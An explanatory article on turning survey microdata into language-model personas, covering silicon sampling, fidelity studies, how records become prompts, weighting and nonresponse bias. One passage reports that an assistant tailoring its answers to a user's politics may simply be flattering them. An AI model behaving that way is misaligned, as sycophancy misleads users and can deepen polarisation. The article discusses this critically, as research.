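# Building AI personas from population survey data: validity, privacy and use in safety testing

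## What large social surveys record and how models came to answer in respondents' place

A persona is a description of a person placed in a language model's prompt so that the model answers as that person or treats that person as its user. Many personas are invented by a researcher or another model, but a survey persona is based on a real participant's record from a social survey. To create one, someone turns the participant's coded answers into sentences and gives them to the model. Political scientists tried this with election surveys in 2022, and the practice has since spread to polling, market research and the testing of AI systems. How much can be learned about real people from such a persona depends on what the record contains and how the model uses it.

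### What a survey holds

A large social survey starts from a probability sample, which the organisers draw at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. Everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, and nobody can volunteer. For the British part of the European Social Survey's current round, the fieldwork team draws addresses at random from the Postcode Address File and selects the adult at each one whose birthday comes next, according to UKRI (2026), the UK's public research funder. The planners expected a response rate of 28% for the face-to-face interviews. Because people who refuse may differ from people who agree, surveys also publish a survey weight for each respondent, which is the number of people in the population that respondent represents.

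Everyone in the sample then gets the same questions, with the same wording and answer options. The European Social Survey (2024) has repeated its core questions almost every two years since 2002/03, so researchers can compare a country's answers over time.

AI personas are built from a survey's microdata, the file with one row per respondent, rather than from the totals that newspapers print. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) describes this file for the World Values Survey. Each row is a participant, each column is a question, and the cells hold numbers. A separate codebook gives the meaning of each number, for instance 1 for "Very important", 4 for "Not at all important" and −1 for "Don't know". One row, with the person's background attributes and answers together, is a respondent record. Anyone can add up the rows to compute the answer distribution of a question (the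 share of people choosing each option) or the difference between two groups, but the rows can't be recovered from the totals. For example, totals do not show which people who distrust their neighbours also go to church.

Seven surveys come up again and again in this work:

- The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981. Its seventh wave put 290 common questions to people in 66 countries and territories, and the World Values Survey aimed for the equivalent of a simple random sample of 1,200 adults in every country with more than two million inhabitants. An eighth wave started in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*.
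- The European Values Study is the WVS's European partner, with 59,438 respondents in 36 countries in its latest wave. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* merges the questions that the two have in common into one file of 156,658 respondents.
- The European Social Survey interviews fresh samples every two years in more than thirty nations, and the European Social Survey's *About ESS* offers the data free for non-commercial use.
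- The General Social Survey (GSS) has followed the attitudes and behaviour of American adults since 1972. Its home is NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago.
- The International Social Survey Programme, founded in 1984, has 42 member countries. Each adds a shared block of questions to a survey of its own; NORC's *About the GSS* explains that the GSS carries the American block.
- The American National Election Studies (ANES) go back to 1948, as ICPSR's *American National Election Study (ANES) Series* records. Interviewers question the same people before and after an election. The 2024 study from ANES (2025) has 5,521 respondents.
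- The American Trends Panel is a standing panel to which Pew Research Center (2026) has recruited a new national sample about once a year since 2014. Because members take many surveys, their records grow.

### How a model answers, and what a persona changes

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is the more likely of the two. To write a longer text, the computer draws one token, adds it to the end, and repeats.

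To get a survey answer from a language model, a researcher can type the question, list the options under the letters A, B, C and D, and end with the word "Answer:". The researcher then reads off the model's probabilities for the four letters, discards those of all other tokens, and rescales the four to sum to 100%. If the letters get 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, for example, the rescaled values are 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A single query therefore gives a distribution of answers, like a survey of many people. Alternatively, the researcher can have the model write out an answer many times and count how often it picks each option.

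Conditioning a model on a persona means putting a description of a person before the question. The description shifts the probabilities of what the model writes next without changing the model itself. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tried three ways of wording it: an earlier survey question with the person's answer filled in, a short reply to a biographical question, and a plain instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat.

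The reason for taking descriptions from a survey shows up in a line of probability. Let $V$ be a vote and $B$ a person's background. Then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B).$$

A model trained on internet text learns both $P(V \mid B)$, how people of a given background vote, and $P(B)$, the mix of backgrounds, but its mix overrepresents people who write on the internet. Argyle and colleagues proposed taking $P(B)$ from a representative survey instead, with one persona per respondent, and called the method silicon sampling. The model then supplies only $P(V \mid B)$. If that is wrong for some group, even a perfect sample of personas will not correct the error.

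### The first tests

The method needs a property that Argyle and colleagues called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model match those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it: readers cannot tell generated answers from human ones; readers can infer the persona's background from the answer; the answer follows naturally from the persona in form, tone and content; and the generated data show the same patterns among beliefs, backgrounds and behaviour as human data. They set no numerical threshold for any of these criteria.

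The model was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, so all of these results describe an older model. In one study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, as a sample of Americans had done before. Human judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. In the best-known study, the researchers wrote a first-person backstory for each ANES respondent from up to ten variables, including race, age, ideology, party identification and church attendance. They then compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two candidates' names after the words "In 2016, I voted for". The tetrachoric correlation, a measure for pairs of two-way choices, between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. The simulated vote matched the reported one in 85% to 89% of cases.

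Much of this success probably came from the party label. For strong partisans, whose votes are easy to predict, simulated and real votes agreed 97% of the time in each year. For independents who lean to neither party, agreement was 59%, 62% and 53%, the last barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reasonably point out that political scientists also find these voters the hardest to predict. The vote totals were less impressive than the correlations. GPT-3 put Donald Trump's share in 2020 at 47.2%, compared with 41.2% among the respondents. Its training text ended in 2019, which makes 2020 the hardest of the three years to predict, but six points is still a large error by polling standards.

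Their last study went beyond voting and had GPT-3 predict a respondent's answer to a twelfth question from their answers to eleven others. The association between pairs of items, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, was on average only 0.026 lower than in the human data. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) later reran this task on 500 of the respondents under many different configurations. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that a simulated respondent would match the individual whose backstory it was given. A simulated respondent built for that more ambitious goal, reproducing one particular person, is called a digital twin.

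Santurkar and colleagues started from the opposite end and first asked whose opinions a model gives when nobody has supplied a persona. They took 1,498 questions from Pew's panel, computed the answer distributions of 60 American groups, and compared them with those of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Their score allows for near misses. For a question with $N$ ordered options it is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

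where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of probability, counted in steps along the scale, that one must move to turn one distribution into the other. If every human picks the first of four options and the model always picks the second, $W$ is 1 and the score 0.67. If the model always picks the fourth, the score is 0.

On most topics, the gap between the models and the American public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. The newest model in the set, text-davinci-003, often put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people within real groups disagree. Adding a group description to the prompt moved most models towards that group, but the gains were modest, and the groups that a model had matched badly before were still matched less well than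 the others.

These models are also out of date, and the ranking of groups was called into question within months. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly survey, whose 2019 public file covers about 3.2 million people. All 43 models in a later revision of the paper favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options and averaged over the orders, the untuned models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. GPT-4 came closest to the census data, but its answers were closer to that data than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

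This weakens part of Santurkar and colleagues' result, because a model that answers nearly at random would produce the same ranking of groups. The untuned models had seemed to best represent people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, and these groups' own answers were the most evenly spread. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models had seemed to represent poorly, had the least evenly spread answers.

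The census results are weaker evidence against silicon sampling. The main runs gave the models no persona, and a model without one has no clear right answer when asked its sex. Argyle and colleagues also didn't need the model to represent people in the right proportions, because the survey supplies those proportions. However, the bias towards A can affect any study that reads answers off letter probabilities, with or without a persona, unless the researcher shuffles the options.

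### Answering as the person, or serving the person

A survey persona can be used in a prompt for two different purposes. Suppose a record describes a widowed man of 72 with a small pension who says that most people can be trusted. A researcher can have a model answer further survey questions as him. The model is then a simulated respondent, and if he answered those questions in the survey, the researcher can check the model's answers against his. An evaluator can instead make him the user of an AI assistant, who writes that a friendly caller has offered him an investment and asks how to transfer his savings. If a model plays him, it is a simulated user, and the evaluator is testing the assistant's reply. No survey contains that conversation, so nobody can look up whether the man would have written such a message.

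Success at simulating respondents does not guarantee success at serving users, or the reverse. A model that answers as a Republican when told to be one is doing well as a simulated respondent. An assistant that gives Republican answers because its user is a Republican may just be flattering them, and Santurkar and colleagues warned that this kind of steering could deepen polarisation and echo chambers. Zhao and colleagues' work involves both tasks. They want models to give safe and personalised responses to users from different cultures, but their test has the model predict a WVS participant's rating from country, urban or rural residence and education. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from before 2025, came reasonably close to the human distribution on 75% of the questions. Such predictions are at most a first step towards serving a user well, and Zhao and colleagues add that a deployed model should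 avoid stereotypes and should not always tie its output to a user's demographics.

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) found 75 preprints since the start of 2023 that make substantive use of simulated respondents. In 66 of them, the researchers question the model a little at a time and reset it in between, as Argyle and colleagues did. In 17, they ask for many answers in a single prompt. These counts include eight preprints that use both methods. Lam and colleagues tested both on the 2,012 Singaporean respondents of the WVS, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate each person thirty times with each method. Questioning the model a little at a time took 335 hours of computing and cost $604. Using single prompts took 50 hours and cost $302, with results at least as good. Both methods produced moderately accurate averages but too narrow a spread of opinion.

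Pollsters' uses of models range from harmless to contentious. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report for the American pollsters' professional association, describes three. Survey teams have models fill in a draft questionnaire to find broken question routes before any human sees it. Some researchers use generated answers to fill gaps in real data. Some vendors sell "samples" with no human respondents, which the task force considers particularly risky. The report avoids the word "sample" for generated answers because no people were sampled. Pew ran its own test of simulated answers in 2026.

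Market researchers use simulated respondents mainly for early work such as pretests and pilot studies. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that the firm PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes its reaction to a product idea in free text, and software places that reaction on a rating scale by its similarity to reference statements, so the model never has to choose among lettered options. The paper reports results from 57 surveys on personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The method's agreement with human rankings of purchase intent was about 90% of the agreement between people's own ratings when they repeat the survey.

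Safety evaluators need simulated users to test how an assistant treats different people, including people who are easy to harm and people who mean harm to others, because exposing real people of either kind to an untested system is risky. Evaluators can use a survey to estimate how many such people there are and what else they believe, but the model writes the simulated users' messages.

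## How a respondent's record is turned into a persona

A row of microdata is a string of numbers, which a researcher has to turn into text for a model. The researcher decides which columns to use, how to handle gaps, how to word each answer and which answers to hold back for testing. The record of an invented respondent, Carol, will serve as an example. She is 61, married and retired, lives in the American Midwest, finished high school and leans Republican. She told the interviewer that she goes to church about once a month, that sex between two adults of the same sex is not wrong at all, that people should need a police permit to buy a gun, and that the government should do more to reduce income differences. She declined to give her income. The researcher wants a model to predict her answer to one more question, which asks whether divorce should be easier to obtain, more difficult to obtain,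 or stay as it is.

### From codes to text

The first step is to convert the survey's codebook into a form that software can use. Most surveys still publish the codebook as a PDF, so for *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues wrote programs to extract the questions and answer options. They also sorted the variables by type, which keeps columns about the interviewer or the survey weight out of the personas, and removed variables that duplicate one another. If a respondent's answer on divorce appears in two columns and a researcher hides only one for a test, the persona still contains the answer.

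The next step is choosing which variables to include. Many studies use a short fixed list, as Argyle and colleagues did. *German General Social Survey Personas* (Rupprecht, Fröhling and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks variables by how well they predict other variables. It provides one persona for each of the 5,246 people who took part in the German General Social Survey in 2023, based on the openly available file of 579 variables. Every persona includes core demographics. The researchers set aside 27 questions for testing and dropped technical columns, which left 406 variables. For each one, they trained a random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, to predict it from the other 405, and recorded the ten most useful predictors. Adding up the predictors' scores gave a ranking of 380 variables, and users can include the top two, the top four, and so on up to all 380.

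No respondent has answered everything, because the German survey, like many large ones, asks only part of the sample some blocks of questions. Of the 5,246 respondents, 3,374 answered both of the top two questions, 821 answered all of the top eight, and nobody answered all of the top sixteen. When all 380 variables are included, the average persona contains 242 of them. Rupprecht and colleagues leave missing answers out of the description, so Carol's persona would not mention her income. They keep every respondent because a collection of only complete records would be less representative.

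A researcher could also fill the gap with a guess, but then part of the persona would no longer come from the respondent's own answers. A template can introduce such a guess by accident. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), the template for the 2016 American election study inserts "I like to discuss politics with my family and friends" if the cell holds "Yes", and otherwise "I never discuss politics with my family or friends". Unless someone removes the blank cells first, a respondent who skipped the question gets a persona who never discusses politics with family or friends.

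The text can be a list of labelled fields or running prose. Rupprecht and colleagues tried both and saw little difference in the results. Prose is slightly less accurate, because a model usually writes it. Two of the researchers checked 80 prose personas against the fields and judged 69 of them accurate. In the others, the model had left out an attribute or mishandled things like double negatives. Labelled fields need some rewriting too, since survey questions are long and often make sense only after the previous question. Fröhling and colleagues had GPT-5.1 shorten each question so that it and its answer could be understood on their own.

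Wording may still affect the results, so *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) uses ten hand-written versions of its persona template in each country, with different phrasing and sentence order.

### From the model's reply to an answer distribution

The finished prompt contains the persona, the question, the answer options and an instruction to answer as this person would. The researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to the options, have the model write a reply, or ask it for percentages, such as "A: 30%, B: 40%, C: 30%".

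Written replies need checking because some are not valid answers. In Rupprecht and colleagues' tests, 1.4% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 9.9% of those from Qwen3-8B were invalid. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use software to send an invalid reply back to the model with the error message, up to four times. They count any remaining failure as a wrong answer.

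To get from single personas to a population, the researcher averages. For a question $q$, an answer option $r$ and $N$ personas,

$$p(r \mid q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(r \mid q, \text{persona}_n).$$

If Carol's persona puts 50% on "more difficult" and two others put 20% and 80% on it, the estimate for the three together is 50%. When the model writes one reply per persona, each term is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and the formula becomes an ordinary count. (The equal shares $1/N$ also assume that every respondent stands for the same number of people, which survey weights can correct.)

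Taking each persona's most likely option can give a very different result. If every persona puts 60% on "more difficult", the formula gives 60%, while the most likely options add up to 100%. Lowering a model's temperature setting makes it favour its most likely outputs more strongly, which pushes estimates towards the second kind of result. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, found that lower temperatures made the estimated averages worse with every type of prompt they tried.

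Adding more personas helps only up to a point. In Abels and colleagues' tests, the error fell quickly over the first few personas and then levelled off. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) reports little improvement beyond 30 personas per demographic group.

### What goes into the persona

The simplest version of Carol has only her background: "You are a 61-year-old married woman from the Midwest. You finished high school and are retired." Other details from her record can be added. Jia and colleagues measured how much some of these additions help, using the Dutch LISS panel, in which the same people answer questions year after year. They built personas from 34 background variables and from answers given before 2023, then tested them on the same people's later answers. Each of their two tasks covered 500 respondents. The table gives GPT-5.4's results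 on the panel's core questionnaires. The last column shows the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when simulated and human answer distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

| What the model gets | Answers that match the person's own | Distance from human answer distributions |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| Background | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a written profile | 52.1% | 0.338 |
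| The same, plus earlier answers that share words with the question | 52.9% | 0.315 |
| The same, plus earlier answers close to it in meaning | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Background alone accounts for about 70% of the total fall in distance, and each of the other additions helps less. The gain in matching individuals is small, about five points in total. Switching models made little difference. With the best persona, Gemini 3 Flash matched 53.6% of answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 51.0%.

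**Raw earlier answers.** The most direct addition is a list of Carol's answers to the interviewer, such as "How often do you attend religious services? About once a month." The German collection works this way. Rupprecht and colleagues tested it with five open models and got the best results from the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, when they gave it core demographics and only the top two answers. Those two answers are informative enough that the researchers also used them to identify conservative respondents. Longer lists mostly made this model's answer distributions worse.

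The baseline was random forests trained on the same attributes plus real answers to the test question from up to 512 respondents. The model had no such answers, yet it came closer to the human distribution on 13 of the 27 questions, which is impressive for a model from before 2025. The random forests, a much older method, did at least as well on the other 14.

One way to turn a record into a persona is to have a model summarize it. Jia and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read each person's earlier answers and write a profile of up to 1,500 words under seven headings, such as values, reasoning style and biases. They instructed it to look for general tendencies and not to repeat single answers. Carol's profile might describe her as traditional in her habits and tolerant in her moral judgments. It is hard to say whether it would include her view on gun permits.

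Lee and colleagues tested how well such summaries carry over from one kind of data to another. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, write personas from film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys, then used these personas to predict answers in five target surveys. The results were mostly disappointing. On the General Social Survey, predictions misplaced 15.1% of the answers when the model was told a single fact about the group ("You are Male"), and between 16.3% and 19.2% when it was given the summary personas.

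Much of the mismatch arose because the model had to guess people's demographics from their reviews and purchases, which put many personas in the wrong group. Using people's true demographics to assign the personas improved the match substantially. Summaries of a person's other answers to the same survey also did better, and they carried over better to new questions when they included more answers. This is fairly good news for survey personas, because a respondent's record contains their real age, sex and education.

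With **retrieval**, software can search the record for the answers most relevant to the question at hand instead of listing them all. Jia and colleagues tried two kinds of search. One counts the words that an earlier question shares with the new ones. The other compares the questions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For the question on divorce, a search by meaning would probably bring up Carol's answers on church and same-sex relations and leave out gun permits. The two kinds of search did about equally well, and personas with retrieved answers had the best results overall. Jia and colleagues always added the retrieved answers to the written profile, so the study does not show how well they would do alone.

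**Descriptors of values.** Abels and colleagues used ten items of the World Values Survey that place people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression. A model wrote one sentence for every possible answer to each item, and a persona consists of the sentences that match the respondent's answers. One of Carol's might be, "You see nothing wrong with homosexuality, though you are not especially liberal on other matters." The second half is a hedge, included because a model otherwise tends to infer a whole political identity from one answer. Personas with unhedged sentences had larger errors.

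The test covered 35 other questions from the survey, twelve models and ten countries, nine of them chosen because their values are at the extremes of the world's range. It measured the error in each country's average answer. Value personas had smaller errors than a bare country name or demographic personas in most model-country pairs, and the gains were largest for countries such as Ghana, which probably rarely appear in the models' training text. Value personas also had smaller errors than the same answers given in raw form. Some of the gain may come from overlap between the personas and the test questions, since a sentence about homosexuality is closely related to a question on whether divorce is justifiable.

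The value personas' answers still varied less than people's do. Raising the temperature to some value $T$ above 1 spreads them out, but it also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues correct for this with an extra factor. If $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ and $r_k$ its position on the scale, the new probability is

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k},$$

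with $\beta$ set so that the average stays where it was. Take a four-point scale with probabilities of 5%, 80%, 10% and 5%, and an average of 2.15. At $T = 2$ these become 13.5%, 54%, 19% and 13.5%, and the average drifts to 2.33. The extra factor turns them into roughly 18%, 57%, 16% and 9%, which brings the average back to 2.15 with a wider spread than at the start. The right $T$ has to come from real answers to other questions.

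**Departures from the party line.** A persona that mentions a party often gives that party's answer to everything. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) counters this by stating where a person differs from people with similar politics. Carol's persona could describe her as noticeably more liberal on abortion and sexual morality than most people who share her general politics. Each persona also gets a level of political engagement and a rating of six broad values. Highly engaged personas have no departures and those with low engagement have many, in line with research showing that people who follow politics closely hold more consistent party views.

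The sentence would be true of Carol only by chance, because the software draws the departures at random without using respondents' answers. She could just as easily get a conservative departure on sexual morality. The method is meant to produce a realistic population, not a likeness of Carol. The obvious alternative is to base the departures on her real answers, but this would use more of her record.

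Bang and colleagues tested the method on three American surveys and compared it with six other kinds of persona, all adjusted to match published totals for each party. They measured how far the correlations between answers differed from those among people, and whether a simulated respondent gave the same answer when asked twice. Consistency matters because random answers weaken correlations, which can make an overly partisan population look more human. With Qwen3.8-27B, on a survey that had questioned people again after ten days, the new personas had a correlation error of 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people, and were 95% as consistent as people. The other personas had errors between 1.46 and 1.87 but were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people. When the researchers made them answer as consistently as people, their errors rose to between 2.24 and 2.54. At equal consistency,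 the new method had the lowest error on all three surveys with both of the open models. The gains with GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed model, were partial.

Bang and colleagues sharpen each persona's probabilities, while Abels and colleagues flatten them, because the two methods have different goals. To get the right spread of answers to a single question, the variation can lie within personas or between them. To get personas with stable opinions, the variation has to lie between them, so flattening would do harm.

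### Which attributes are worth adding

Fröhling and colleagues gave every persona five attributes and varied how they chose them. They used four surveys from Germany and the United States, twenty test questions from each, and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The best method, and one of the simplest, was to take the five variables that correlate most strongly with the test question. Choosing variables by random-forest importance also did well. Both methods beat asking the model to choose the five. The models' choices also varied between runs. Even for the most consistent model, Llama 3.3 70B, the attribute it chose most often was among the five in only 58% of runs on average.

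Selecting questions by correlation also worked better than selecting those with the most similar wording, which is close to what retrieval does. Carol's church attendance may predict her view of divorce better than her answer to another question that mentions marriage. A search that ranked earlier answers by correlation might therefore improve on Jia and colleagues' results. But computing a correlation with the divorce question requires some real answers to it. Fröhling and colleagues suggest using older data on the same or a similar question, which works for established topics but not for new ones. They also did not compare their methods with five attributes picked at random, so it is hard to say how much careful selection helps overall.

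The same study also found that personas worked better on questions that divide people than on questions where nearly everyone agrees, while models without a persona did better where people agree. Jia and colleagues found their personas most accurate where people agreed, but the two studies measured accuracy differently. Jia and colleagues counted correct guesses about individuals, which are easy when almost everyone gives the same answer, while Fröhling and colleagues compared whole answer distributions. On a near-unanimous question, a model's default answer is usually already the majority's, so a persona can only move the model away from it.

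More attributes can also make personas harder to tell apart. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) recorded a model's internal activity while it answered as different personas. As education, decision style and background were added to age and gender, the average distance between personas fell by more than half. This alone is weak evidence of a problem, because personas can be closer together inside the model without being less accurate. The paper's marketing tests are more worrying. Personas with only age and gender predicted behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written automatically and 50.7% for profiles written by experts. These profiles described ideal customers rather than real people, so the result doesn't carry over directly to survey personas, but it fits the German finding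 that two good answers work better than a long list. Each added field also makes the respondent easier to identify.

### One question at a time or all at once

A researcher with 27 questions for Carol can put them in 27 separate prompts or in one. Researchers usually use separate prompts, partly because Argyle and colleagues did and partly because older models performed poorly on long prompts. Separate prompts also keep one answer from influencing the next. In a real interview, though, earlier answers can influence later ones. Carol remembered her answer about church when the interviewer asked about divorce, so a single prompt is in this respect closer to a real interview.

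In Lam and colleagues' comparison, a single prompt did at least as well as separate prompts and used about 1,450 tokens per simulated person instead of 4,000. The test covered 8 questions on immigration and 19 on ethics, and neither method was good at reproducing which opinions go together. The study covered only one model and one country, but none of its results favored separate prompts.

Asking a model all of a persona's questions at once may make its answers too consistent, because it can see its earlier ones. In Bang and colleagues' data, GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions together, and its answers on unrelated issues were 4.6 times as correlated as people's. For the two open models, which answered each question separately, the ratio was between 1.6 and 3.2. The difference could equally be a trait of GPT-6.1-Sol, since nobody ran it both ways. Jia and colleagues asked questions in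 batches of up to 20 from the same study.

### When a model writes the persona

All of Carol's variants start from a real person, even if a model does some of the writing, but many other personas do not. For example, a prompt in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) instructs a model to turn a short seed description into a person from Germany with "typical views on family life", work and welfare. The model then supplies the typical views that a survey is supposed to measure.

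Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured the effect of letting a model write more of each persona. They began with 1,000 personas for each US state, drawn from census data and containing only facts such as age, sex, race and state. In the second version, a model added objective details such as income and occupation, choosing from census categories. In the third, the model also added subjective details, including political affiliation and leisure interests. In the fourth, the model wrote a free description. Six open models produced about a million personas.

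The personas with no model-written content came closest to real election results. Simulated voters moved further left with each addition of model-written content, and when Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the free descriptions and cast the votes for 2024, the Democrats won every state. The same drift appeared with other pairings of models, and in the 2016 and 2020 elections, although those results were presumably in the training data. Outside politics, personas with more model-written detail more often chose a greener but more expensive car, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. There are no human answers to those questions for comparison, so they can't show whether the drift is an error. The descriptions also became more positive in tone as the model wrote more.

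These models are from before 2025, and current ones may skew less or in another direction. The weak point was that census data don't include party, so the model had to invent one for every voter, whereas Carol's record includes hers.

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to use invented life stories while keeping the personas representative of real populations. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, they gave models not yet trained as assistants the prompt "Tell me about yourself", which produced about 10,000 life stories. They repeatedly asked each story's narrator for age, education and other traits to estimate how likely each trait was. Then they matched stories to real members of Pew's panel so that the traits agreed as well as possible. Carol would get the life story of an invented woman of about 60, with Carol's own demographics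 added at the end. With 2024 models, the simulated answer distributions on three Pew surveys were up to 18% closer to the human ones than with simpler personas, and measures of consistency improved by up to 27%. Such backstories were among the six kinds of persona that did worse than Bang and colleagues' at equal consistency.

Rupprecht and colleagues compared 500 of their survey-based German personas with 500 from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented characters with no link to Germany or to any survey. To the researchers' surprise, the two sets came about equally close to the real German answers when averaged over the population. For a national average on a single question, it may therefore matter little where the personas come from. But a researcher can compare the answer Carol's persona gives on divorce with the one Carol gave, whereas a PersonaHub character has no real answer to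 compare with.

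## Whom a set of survey personas represents

Carol's persona describes one woman, but researchers usually want a set of personas to describe the adults of a country. The set can't represent those adults better than the survey behind it does. If the survey missed a group, the personas miss it too, whichever model is used. Survey weights can correct some of these gaps, but only by giving more weight to some of the people who did take part.

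### Who is missing

*balance* (2023), which describes a survey-weighting package, gives a standard list of the ways a sample can misrepresent its population. Coverage error arises when the list organisers draw from leaves people out, sampling error when they draw only some of the people on it, and nonresponse error when some of the people drawn do not answer. Interviewing more people reduces sampling error but not the other two.

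Coverage gaps are the hardest to repair because the survey file contains nobody from the missing groups on whom to base a persona. The European Social Survey interviews people aged 15 and over in private households, so prisoners, care home residents and people sleeping rough cannot be selected. Whole countries are missing from some surveys too. The seventh wave of the World Values Survey reached 66 countries and territories, about a third of the world's total. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) write in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans’ Distributional Responses* that coverage of key demographic groups is declining in political polls.

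Rothschild and colleagues warn that simulated answers become riskier where a group is sparse or absent in the human data. They also suspect that simulation is least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach. If so, personas that a model invents to fill gaps in a survey will be least accurate where researchers most want them, and there will be few real answers to check them against.

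**Nonresponse** affects even people whom the list covers. If a fraction $r$ of the sample responds, the error in an average is

$$\text{bias} = (1-r)\,(\bar y_{\text{respondents}} - \bar y_{\text{nonrespondents}}).$$

The planners of the British fieldwork expected a 28% response rate. If, hypothetically, 60% of respondents said most people can be trusted, compared with 50% of everyone else, the true share would be 52.8% and the survey would be 7.2 percentage points too high. Ten times as many interviews at the same response rate would not reduce that error. An error in this direction is plausible, since people who distrust strangers may well be less willing to let an interviewer in. The personas would then be too trusting as a group, even if each one matched its respondent perfectly.

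The size of such errors is hard to estimate because nonrespondents' opinions are mostly unknown. Elections provide a rare check. A statistics blog post, *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), cites work by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues that found polls' actual errors were about twice as large as sampling error would suggest. Those polls were not probability samples, so the factor of two may not apply to the big social surveys.

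Surveys that interview people twice lose some of them between interviews. *ElectionSim* (2024), an election simulator, uses the 2020 American National Election Study, which interviewed 8,280 people before the election and 7,453 of them again afterwards. Anyone who builds personas from both interviews loses the other 827, a tenth of the sample. People uninterested in politics are probably overrepresented among them.

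### Blank, wrong and outdated answers

A researcher who keeps only complete records has to drop a respondent who took part but declined to give her income. Participation has already filtered the sample, and this filters it again, with losses that grow with every attribute required. If 2% of respondents skip each question, independently of whether they skip other questions, only 55% have complete records on thirty questions.

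How much dropping incomplete records skews the sample depends on why answers are missing. In the German collection, many are missing because the organisers put some questions to only part of the sample. If they choose that part at random, the complete records should still resemble the whole. But dropping everyone who refused to state their income leaves only people willing to disclose it.

Sometimes dropping records makes little difference. *Answering the persona, not the person* kept labels such as "Refusal" in its personas, but found the same result when it repeated its main comparison between models and people without the incomplete personas. In one of its experiments, only 39 of 1,000 personas had such a label, possibly in part because the personas included how people felt about their household income, from "living comfortably" to "very difficult", rather than the amount.

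Some survey organisations fill in missing answers before publication, using the answers of similar respondents. This keeps people with incomplete answers in the data, but it also copies other respondents' errors. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) compared eighteen income and benefit variables in the survey behind official US poverty statistics with administrative records from more than two decades. For nearly half of the variables, the bias exceeded 40%. The main cause was that people did not report benefits they had received, and this underreporting carried over into the values filled in for others.

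These findings are about money, and opinions have no administrative record to check them against. They still matter for personas, which often include income. A persona made from such a record may describe a family that gets by without help when the real family depends on it. (Careless respondents, who tick answers without reading, cause a related problem.)

Survey records also become outdated. The merged file of the European Values Study and the World Values Survey contains interviews from 2017 to 2022. Anyone under 27 today was too young for a survey of adults in 2017, and a respondent who was 61 then is now about 70. A researcher can update that respondent's age in the prompt, but the opinions still date from 2017. Reweighting the file to match today's population corrects the mix of ages, but not opinions that have changed since the interviews.

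### How weights change the answer

A survey weight usually combines several corrections. If an interviewer selects one adult per address, someone who lives with two other adults has a third of the chance of being selected that someone who lives alone has, so needs three times the weight. Organisers then adjust the weights so that the weighted sample matches known population totals. If men under 30 are 10% of the population but 5% of the respondents, this step doubles their weights. In files that cover several countries, the weights may also include a factor for each country's size.

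With weights $w_n$, the estimated share of people choosing option $r$ on question $q$ becomes

$$p(r \mid q) = \frac{\sum_n w_n\, p(r \mid q, \text{persona}_n)}{\sum_n w_n}.$$

In the earlier example, Carol's persona put 50% on making divorce more difficult and two others put 20% and 80% on it, so the plain average is 50%. If Carol stands for 30,000 people and the other two for 10,000 and 20,000, the weighted average is 55%.

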